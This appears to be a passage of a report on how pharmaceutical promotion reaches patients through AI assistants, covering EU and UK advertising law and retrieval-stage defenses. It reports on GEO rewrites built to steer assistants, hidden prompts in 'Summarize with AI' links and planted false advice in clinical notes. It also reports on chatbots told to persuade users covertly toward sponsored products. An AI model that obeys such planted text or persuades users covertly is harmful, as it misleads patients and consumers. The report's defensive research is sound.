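The European Court of Justice held in *EUROAPTIEKA* (2022) that promotion can count as advertising medicines even if it doesn't name a specific one. The court reasoned that a company could otherwise escape the ban on advertising prescription drugs by promoting every medicine for a disease at once. It also confirmed that purely informative material, with no promotional intent, is not advertising.

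A 2025 judgment on the mail-order pharmacy DocMorris limited what counts as advertising of medicines. According to BDK Advokati's *New CJEU clarification on advertising of medicinal products*, a campaign for a pharmacy's whole range of prescription medicines does not count if it only seeks to influence where customers buy them. This exception would not help brand A's maker, which wants more patients to take its migraine drug, wherever they buy it.

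*EUROAPTIEKA* matters most for web pages about diseases. Suppose brand A's maker publishes a page advising people with four migraines a month to ask their doctor about preventive tablets. In the United States, the drug advertising rules largely do not apply to such a page if it does not identify a particular drug. In the EU, the page does not qualify for the exemption for disease information because it mentions tablets, and a regulator can treat it as advertising if its purpose is to increase prescriptions. A page about migraine triggers that does not mention medicines would still be exempt.

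The regulator can act against the disease page if the page is promotional. It does not need to show that the maker caused an assistant to add brand A's name to advice from the page. The assistant's answer counts as advertising only if it has a promotional purpose of its own.

### The United Kingdom's regulator

The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. An advertisement includes anything designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or use of a medicine, and nobody may publish one to the public if it is likely to lead to the use of a prescription medicine. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* defines publishing to include "causing or procuring" publication by another person. This rule would clearly cover a maker that pays a blogger to praise brand A. It is less clear that a maker "procures" a chatbot's answer by writing a page that the chatbot happens to retrieve.

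The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the regulations. In its main guidance, the Blue Guide, the agency warns that journalists, publishers and public relations agencies, as well as drug makers, can break the rules, according to Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2024* (2024).

The MHRA has applied this to independent publishing. It upheld a complaint about a magazine article on Botox (MHRA, *Promotion of a Prescription-Only Medicine on online Women's Health Magazine UK*, 2022). The publisher, Hearst UK, replied that it had intended the article to be balanced and factual, but removed it. The MHRA objected that the article named the product, highlighted its qualities and identified a UK supplier. A chatbot's answer could easily do all three, especially if it links to an online clinic.

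The MHRA also acts against promotion that names no brand. It considers that references to "weight loss injections" or GLP-1 drugs can promote prescription medicines. Three companies changed advertisements after complaints in December 2025, according to the MHRA's *Medicinal treatment services for weight loss December 2025* (2026).

The MHRA's guidance for clinics and online pharmacies, *Advertising of medicines*, dates from November 2020 and fits chatbots poorly. The agency concentrates on home pages, which are not allowed to name prescription drugs, so that casual visitors do not see them promoted. Inner pages can name drugs in a balanced overview of treatments, and the agency does not routinely review these pages. But a chatbot can retrieve a passage from an inner page for someone who never chose to open it, and may omit the rest of the overview.

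The same guidance gives low priority to tags that make a website easier to find, because visitors do not usually notice them. In GEO, such tags can affect which text an assistant uses. The MHRA last updated the Blue Guide in March 2025, and its published list of changes does not mention AI.

### The industry code and search results

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) handles complaints under the British drug industry's own code. The code defines promotion as activity by a drug company or with its authority, so it covers independent publishers less broadly than the law does.

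The ruling closest to GEO is the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3812/8/23 NO BREACH OF THE CODE*, completed in November 2024. A member of the public complained that Google searches led to promotional pages for Sialanar, a prescription medicine made by Proveca. The pages asked visitors to confirm they were health professionals, but anyone could read the pages' opening sentences in the search results. Proveca replied that it had stopped search engine optimization three months before the complaint. It said its site was the second result for the brand name but only the 79th for the active ingredient, glycopyrronium.

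The panel found no breach. It was concerned that Google's indexing could lead the public to material for professionals, but attributed the results to Google's algorithms and not to "any act or omission by Proveca". The panel considered that Proveca had no control over the indexing "in the absence of SEO". A company paying for GEO at the time would find it harder to use that defense.

Giving everyone access to promotional material is a clearer violation. In PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3749/3/23*, the panel found that AGB-Pharma had breached the code with a promotional web page that the public could open.

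*AI Overviews and gated content*, by the marketing agency Medico Digital, notes that the PMCPA has not ruled on Google's AI Overviews, but warns that drug companies are typically strictly liable for promotional content they originate, even if someone else redisplays or changes it. The Proveca ruling does not support so broad a rule, since the panel considered who controlled the search results. The agency also sells audits to companies worried about this risk. Its more useful warning is that software may be able to copy text from a page even when a pop-up hides it from human visitors.

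The PMCPA's advice on AI, last revised in June 2025, covers companies' own use of the technology. PMCPA (2025) states that using AI does not relieve a company of its responsibilities, and cites the rule that a qualified signatory must certify promotional material in its final form, after which nobody may change it. A drug company's chatbot could hardly meet that rule if it wrote new promotional text for every doctor.

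PMCPA's *Social media principles* (2026) makes a general distinction between information that a company sends out and information that people must search for, which is less likely to count as promotion. A page that patients have to look up is the second kind. But if the company optimizes the page so that assistants mention its drug to people who did not ask about it, it is using the page more like information it sends out.

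### What the EU's digital laws add

The Digital Services Act protects online services from liability for some information that other people provide. Google relied on this protection in a German case over an AI Overview that wrongly linked two publishing companies to a warning about another business, according to UTS (2026). In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for the false statements (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). The case was about defamation, and other courts may disagree. If they follow it, an AI company could not defend a drug recommendation by saying that the information came from the seller. A regulator would still have to prove that the recommendation was promotional.

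The Act does create some duties that apply before anyone complains. Online platforms must label advertisements and identify who paid for them, and they may not target advertisements using profiles based on people's health data. Very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public health. This duty applies to Google Search and to any assistant that the European Commission designates as a very large search engine. Unlawful drug advertising is illegal content, so a company that runs such an assistant would have to consider whether the assistant spreads it, though the duty does not require every medical answer to be balanced.

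The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but does not require them to disclose that a retrieved page came from a drug maker. It also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that recommended a dangerous drug because of a secret payment might violate this ban. An assistant that favored one of several suitable medicines probably would not, because the harm would usually be too small. The Act sets stricter duties for some AI medical devices, but general assistants are not normally medical devices.

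### Proving the purpose

The European approach covers independent promoters and disease pages that US drug advertising law largely does not. It also bans company pages that promote prescription drugs to the public, even if they state every risk. But when an assistant repeats information from such a page without being paid to, the answer may have no promotional purpose.

When a seller has such a purpose, outsiders may struggle to prove it. In the Proveca case, the complainant had two screenshots and could not show that the company was using search optimization when the searches took place. A patient who complained about a chatbot's answer would face the same problem, and the chatbot might answer differently when the panel tried the question. The most useful evidence would be the company's instructions to its agency, which the patient would not have.

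Agencies' public statements provide some evidence of why pages are written. O'Donnell describes GEO as a way to shape the context from which AI learns, and lists machines as a new audience for drug brands alongside patients and health professionals. This shows what the agency sells, but not why a client wrote a particular page. A company might argue that a page written for machines does not fall under the UK ban, which applies to advertisements aimed wholly or mainly at the public. That argument should fail if the company was relying on assistants to pass the message to patients.

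British drug companies may soon find it harder to blame Google's algorithms when AI Overviews uses their promotional pages. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over how generative AI uses their search content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). If drug companies can use those controls, the PMCPA could treat a company's decision to leave its promotional pages open to AI Overviews as the "act or omission" that it did not find in Proveca's case.

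## Safeguards for medical answers

A European regulator can act against a page that promotes a prescription drug, but before it does, assistants may have repeated the page's claims to thousands of patients. The companies that run assistants can intervene earlier because they decide which pages reach the model and the form of its answers.

### Choosing the sources

Businesses that sell treatments already supply many of the sources chatbots cite on some health questions. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The sellers' share ranged from 0.8% for xAI's Grok to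 53% for Meta's Llama.

All six chatbots had access to much the same web, so most of that range probably comes from how each system searches and selects pages, which developers can change. About 17% of the sellers' links led to clinics offering a behavioral therapy for autism that the questions had not mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in searches.

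A developer can program the search step to prefer approved labeling, clinical guidelines and independent reviews, but the best source depends on the question.

| What the patient wants to know | Source to prefer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, interactions and who must not take the drug | Current approved labeling | Seldom compares the drug with others |
| Which treatment to try first | Clinical guideline | Can be years old, and some of its writers may have industry ties |
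| How well a drug works, including off-label | Independent review of all the trials | May not exist for a new drug |
| Recalls and new warnings | Regulator's notices, then the maker's | An assistant may retrieve an outdated copy |
| Price | Pharmacy or insurer data | Depends on the patient's insurance |

Promotional text should rank below all of these as evidence of how well a drug works. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, consumer drug advertisements rarely give numbers for a drug's benefits, and they put its harms in long lists that hide which ones are common or serious. A model that retrieves such text gets little information for comparing two drugs.

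### Filtering pages written to be cited

Preferring certain publishers will not exclude a slanted article on a respected news site, so developers may also need to filter individual pages before the model receives the text. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which researchers added one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, to real hospital notes. The models frequently repeated false advice when it appeared in professional-sounding notes.

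Pages rewritten for chatbots are harder to filter because they may contain nothing false. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEO Defender, a two-stage defense against such pages.

The first stage changes the reranker, a small model that scores the pages a search has found and passes the best few to the assistant. The researchers trained it on sets of three pages: an ordinary page, the same page after a GEO rewrite, and another useful page on the topic. For each page they calculated:

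correction = log(ranking probability after training ÷ ranking probability before training)

A negative correction moves a page down the list. The training pushes the rewritten page's correction below those of the two ordinary pages. It also keeps the ordinary pages' corrections close together, so that the reranker still orders such pages by relevance.

In the second stage, the assistant receives a list of lessons along with the pages. Software compiles the list by comparing answers that resisted a rewritten page with answers that relied on it or ignored good evidence. Some lessons are warnings against overreacting to statistics and citations, which appear in good pages as well as manipulated ones.

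The researchers tested the defense on 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. They used seven GEO methods, four of which they had left out of the training. Averaged over five models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a supporting source fell from 50.32% to 6.20%. A simpler filter that looked for unnatural text achieved almost nothing (50.03%). The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributed:

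| Defense | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages, as a share of their use in a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| General warning about manipulated sources | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| List of lessons only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Reranker and list | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The general warning is the easiest defense to add, since a developer only has to put one sentence in the model's instructions. But it reduced GPT-5.5's use of the rewritten page and of the ordinary pages by the same proportion, about a fifth. For medical answers, the reranker alone may be a better choice than the full defense, because it kept nearly all the ordinary evidence, although it let through about five more rewritten pages per hundred answers.

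These figures measure how often answers used a page, not how often the page misled anyone. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so the same filter could demote an accurate page about a drug's risks because an agency had rewritten it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism, and a filter cannot detect intent. The headline figures also combine all the test questions, so they do not show how well the filter would work for questions about medicines. Agencies could eventually test new rewrites against the filter.

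### The case for using company sources

Drug companies can object that an assistant that distrusts them will lose accurate safety information. A drug's maker collects reports of side effects from many countries and may learn of a problem before anyone else. US rules let it strengthen some warnings in its labeling before the FDA approves the change. An assistant that ignored everything a manufacturer wrote would also have to ignore approved labeling. The GPT-5.5 results support the objection, because general suspicion made the model lose a fifth of its ordinary evidence.

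A developer can avoid much of this loss by having the assistant judge the claim as well as the publisher. When the maker of brand A, the hypothetical migraine drug, warns that it can damage the liver, the assistant should pass the warning on quickly because it goes against the maker's commercial interest. When the same company claims that brand A works faster than brand B, the assistant should look for independent support. A warning about a competitor's drug needs the same check, because it could help the company's sales.

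Under this approach, genuine good news would reach patients more slowly than bad news. The delay matters most for a rare disease with one new treatment, where the company's trial may be the only evidence. The assistant could still report the trial's result if it told the patient that the company ran the trial and that nobody else had confirmed the finding.

### Keeping promotional text out of the model's input

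The Mount Sinai researchers recommend keeping promotional material separate from clinical advice, according to Shryock. For advertisements that an AI company sells, this means the ad system can receive information from the conversation but sends none to the model. The company can test this by putting an invented word in a trial advertisement and searching the model's recorded inputs for it. If the word appears there, advertising text has reached the model.

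Advertising in retrieved web pages needs a different safeguard. Many websites tag sponsored links and paragraphs in their code, and software can remove these before the model receives the page. The software will miss untagged sponsored text and may sometimes delete something useful.

A user may also ask about an advertisement directly. The assistant needs the advertisement's text to answer, but it can leave that text out when the user later asks what else might help with migraine. The conversation then loses some continuity, because the assistant has to retrieve the advertisement again if the user asks, "Is that cheaper than the one in the ad?"

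Websites have also used "Summarize with AI" links to add text to the model's input. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the governance of GEO, cites a Microsoft report that some of these links contained hidden prompts designed to steer the assistant toward recommending particular companies. An assistant could show users any text that a link has added and treat it as the website's words instead of the user's.

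Keeping ads separate from answers is easy where the ad system already runs independently, as OpenAI says it does for ChatGPT. It is harder in a format such as Sponsored Agents, where the sponsor's message is the product. Separation also doesn't remove brand preferences that a model learned in training, which developers have to address in the answer itself.

### What the answer should contain

Suppose a patient asks which drug prevents migraine. A good answer would use the generic name, genericamine, with brand A in brackets. It would state that patients who took it had two fewer migraine days a month than those on a placebo, name the two groups who must not take it, and mention the liver warning. It would also describe alternatives such as amitriptyline, note that the FDA has not approved amitriptyline for migraine, and give a rough price for each drug.

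Generic names and prices matter because models tend to name the original brand even when cheaper versions exist, as Sato and colleagues found. Wanjek reports that Ueda, the study's senior author, wants evaluations of healthcare AI to cover bias toward particular products and how the AI handles costs. Prices are the hardest item to get right because two patients can pay very different amounts for the same tablet. An assistant that lacks reliable prices can at least tell the patient whether a generic is available.

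Every addition makes the answer longer, and patients may skip the part that matters to them. A comparison table can save space and seems to weaken commercial influence. The main test in *Just Ask for a Table* gave a travel assistant hidden instructions listing which airlines were sponsors. The assistant then had to recommend either a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one costing $500 to $700. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models.

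Developers could make such a table the default for questions about choosing a treatment, so that patients would not need to know to ask for one. It would probably work less well for drugs than for flights. A table makes it easy to see that one flight is half the price of another, but two migraine drugs may differ in cost, side effects and convenience, and the choice of rows can favor one of them. A table also would not solve the problem of chatbots promoting harmful products. In another test in the same paper, two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to users in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

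Software can also check an answer before the patient receives it. In 2024, Lopez-Martinez built an early version to detect off-label recommendations. It corrected the question's spelling, picked out drug and disease names, and looked them up in an FDA database of labels for more than 147,000 products. If the answer mentioned a disease missing from the drug's label, a small language model was used to check whether the answer recommended the drug for that disease. The system missed some off-label recommendations, raised some false alarms and checked only for unapproved conditions.

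A current model could compare a whole answer with the drug's labeling and add "not approved for this use" to an off-label suggestion instead of deleting it. But a label check cannot catch an answer that favors an advertised drug over other approved drugs. Research from 2026 addresses that gap by filtering pages before the model uses them, as GEO Defender does, and by testing whether promotional text changes a model's choices.

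Flathers and colleagues note in their audit of mental health advice that nobody has settled who should define a good answer. They describe a ban on recommending any treatment as the most conservative option. Such a ban would stop a chatbot from becoming what they call "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer", but it would also send patients back to search results and advertisements, where sellers have more control over the message.

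### What a label changes

Governments usually respond to hidden advertising by requiring a label. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much a label helps when a chatbot promotes a product. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalog and randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

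Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
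| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning roughly doubled the detection score, but the 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% range from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise, so labels may still have some effect. Even a 12-point fall would leave more than twice as many people choosing sponsored books as expected by chance.

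Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over the neutral chatbot, about six times the reduction that came with labels. An AI company can therefore protect users better by keeping the sponsor's aims out of the model's instructions than by labeling the result. Covert persuasion was less effective than open persuasion, but most people didn't notice it, so regulators could not rely on users to report it.

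A reader loses little by accepting a sponsored book suggestion, because books are a matter of taste. A patient might pay more attention to a sponsorship label on a drug recommendation, and a doctor would still have to agree to the drug. However, *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites other research in which many readers failed to recognize a sponsored recommendation even when the sponsorship was disclosed.

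Labels may be most useful on company-funded disease pages, which readers may not recognize as promotion. *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers*, a review of 12 articles, describes an online experiment by Darmawan and Huh in which disclosing sponsorship affected people's responses only to posts that named no drug. A patient could likewise learn something new from the label "this page comes from a company that sells a migraine drug", but not from a similar label on brand A's own website.

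### Testing the same case with and without promotion

A developer can measure commercial influence with a paired test. The model receives the same patient case many times, half the time with promotional text and half without, and nothing else changes. The result is the shift:

shift = P(drug given ad) − P(drug given no ad)

In the Mount Sinai experiment, the shift was 0.476 − 0.35 = 0.126, or 12.6 points from the rounded percentages. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can estimate the number of answers needed in each half of the test:

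n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.476 × 0.524) ÷ 0.126² ≈ 236

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, with 1.96 corresponding to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 239, so about 240 independent answers in each half are enough.

With 240 answers in each half, the advertised drug would appear about 84 times without the ad and 114 times with it. If every drug on offer were an acceptable treatment, the model would score perfectly against clinical guidelines both times, because that check covers only whether each answer is acceptable. The ad's influence would show up only in how often the model picks one acceptable drug over another.

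Independence matters because a tester learns little about other illnesses from 240 repeats of one migraine case. If the ad's effect varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, the tester would need about 45 different cases to have the same chance of detecting an average shift of 12.6 points, even with unlimited repeats of each case.

Smaller shifts take far more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 35% to 38% requires about 4,000 independent answers in each half. A developer that collected only 240 and found no significant difference could easily have missed a shift of that size, even though it would change 30,000 of every million answers to that kind of question.

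Testers also need to rule out that any added text would have changed the answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam cases to the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but rewording a sentence without altering its meaning changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not establish gender bias. When the researchers applied this kind of comparison to an earlier study of medical models, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect.

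Those percentages include changes in any direction, whereas the shift is moves toward the advertised drug minus moves away from it. Random changes should therefore mostly cancel out, so general instability is unlikely to explain a shift of 12.6 points. Simply mentioning the drug's name could still explain some or all of it. A third version of each case, with a neutral paragraph about the drug, could be used to measure that effect. If models chose the drug 35% of the time with no added text, 41% with the neutral paragraph and 47.6% with the ad, the mention would account for 6 points and the promotion for 6.6.

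Yang and colleagues also found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option is much more sensitive than counting changed answers. If an ad cuts the probability of the usual drug from 95% to 85%, comparing one answer given with the ad to one given without it would probably show no difference. Developers can see these probabilities for their own models, but outsiders testing a consumer chatbot usually see only the text.

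### Whether outside tests match what patients see

Researchers often run large tests through a programming interface, which lets software send questions to a model, while patients use a website or an app. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared the two by sending 117 real shopping questions to both versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each. They sent each question to the consumer version first, then to the programming interface less than a third of a second after capturing the answer.

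On average, the consumer version of ChatGPT and its programming interface had only 12.0% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 14.8%. Ordinary variation explains only part of this gap, because repeating a question on the consumer version produced an overlap of just 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the interface, since the consumer version of ChatGPT did not show which model it was running.

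The researchers asked about products such as phones and collected all the answers from the Netherlands without logging in. Results for medicines could differ. Even so, an auditor who finds that the programming interface rarely cites drug companies should not assume the same of the app. The problem is smaller for a test that puts an ad into the model's input, because it does not depend on which websites a search finds. However, the app may still use a different model or different instructions.

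A useful audit of a medical assistant would repeat each question in the consumer version and record the date, the location, whether the user was logged in, the full answer and every visible source. It should also record the search results where possible, because the links under an answer leave out most of what the search found. ChatGPT's programming interface returned about 37 pages per search but cited about three.

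Without OpenAI's help, auditors cannot remove one page from ChatGPT's live search to see whether the recommendation changes, or check the model's input for advertising. European law may make these tests possible. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to independent audits and data requests from researchers. Those audits would cover commercial influence on drug choice only if the auditors decided to test for it.

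### Corrections and spending in public view

Without a legitimate way to report errors, drug companies will have more reason to rely on GEO. An AI company could offer a single reporting form and publish every request, its evidence and the outcome. One entry might record that brand A's maker reported an outdated dose and enclosed the current labeling. It might also record that the AI company found the error in 18 of 100 test answers, changed how its software retrieves doses, and found no errors in another 100, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Another entry might record that the AI company refused to add a sentence calling brand A faster than brand B.

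The log would let journalists and competitors see whether a manufacturer's requests were one-sided, for example if it reported 40 answers that understated its drug's benefits and none that understated its risks. The form should also be open to doctors, patients and generic manufacturers, who may have no marketing department looking for errors. The main cost would be staff with enough medical knowledge to judge the requests. The AI company would also have to write any corrections itself, because wording supplied by a manufacturer could count as the manufacturer's promotion.

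Disclosing GEO spending would reveal influence that never passes through such a form. Congress could extend Open Payments, the database of drug companies' payments to doctors, to cover what the companies pay GEO agencies for each drug. A spending total would be of limited use without a list of the pages and the questions they target. The rule would also have to cover in-house teams, or companies could avoid it by moving the work in-house, as Pfizer has done. Deciding which ordinary web writing counts as GEO would be difficult, and companies would resist revealing their plans to competitors.

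### Proposals for governing GEO

Wen, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that rebuilds the answer from different evidence, so that users can understand and challenge an assistant's choice of sources. A patient could see that four of the five passages behind an answer came from makers of migraine drugs, and ask for a new answer based on other sources. Few patients may do this, but the panel would also help doctors and auditors.

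They also propose labels on answers that rely on commercially connected sources. To avoid false accusations, the labels would appear only when a source has a clear signal, such as a sponsorship tag, a code that earns the website a commission, or standardized funding information. This would miss many drug company pages about diseases, which may have none of these signals. A developer could also check sources against a list of websites that drug companies own, but the list would not include a review site secretly run by a supplement seller.

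Such labels could put sellers that tag their sponsored pages at a disadvantage, because sellers that hide their involvement would avoid the label. The proposed remedy is to rank pages with concealed sponsorship lower or exclude them, as search engines do with spam. This would work only if the AI company detected concealment often enough that sellers didn't expect to gain from it.

The paper estimates that an outside audit through public programming interfaces would cost roughly $50 to $300. A university or patient charity could afford that, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' results suggest that such an audit would often miss what consumers see. Wen, Zhang and colleagues also suggest supervised test environments, in which AI companies give regulators and researchers controlled access to the search system. The EU's AI Act already requires national authorities to set up such environments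 for AI development, and Britain's medicines regulator runs one for medical AI.

Regulators would still need a standard to test against. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) proposes treating AI-generated search results as digital health communication that must meet standards of transparency and accuracy. An accuracy standard alone would miss answers that shift from one acceptable drug to another, so a regulator could also limit how far answers may shift in a paired test and require developers to repeat the test whenever they change the model or its search system.

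Some technical researchers expect better filters to reduce the need for such rules. Wen, Zhang and colleagues reply that filters mainly target false or malicious text, while much commercial content is accurate and complies with the platform's policies. GEO Defender partly addresses this problem by demoting rewritten pages even when they are true, but it does not show patients who paid for the pages that remain.
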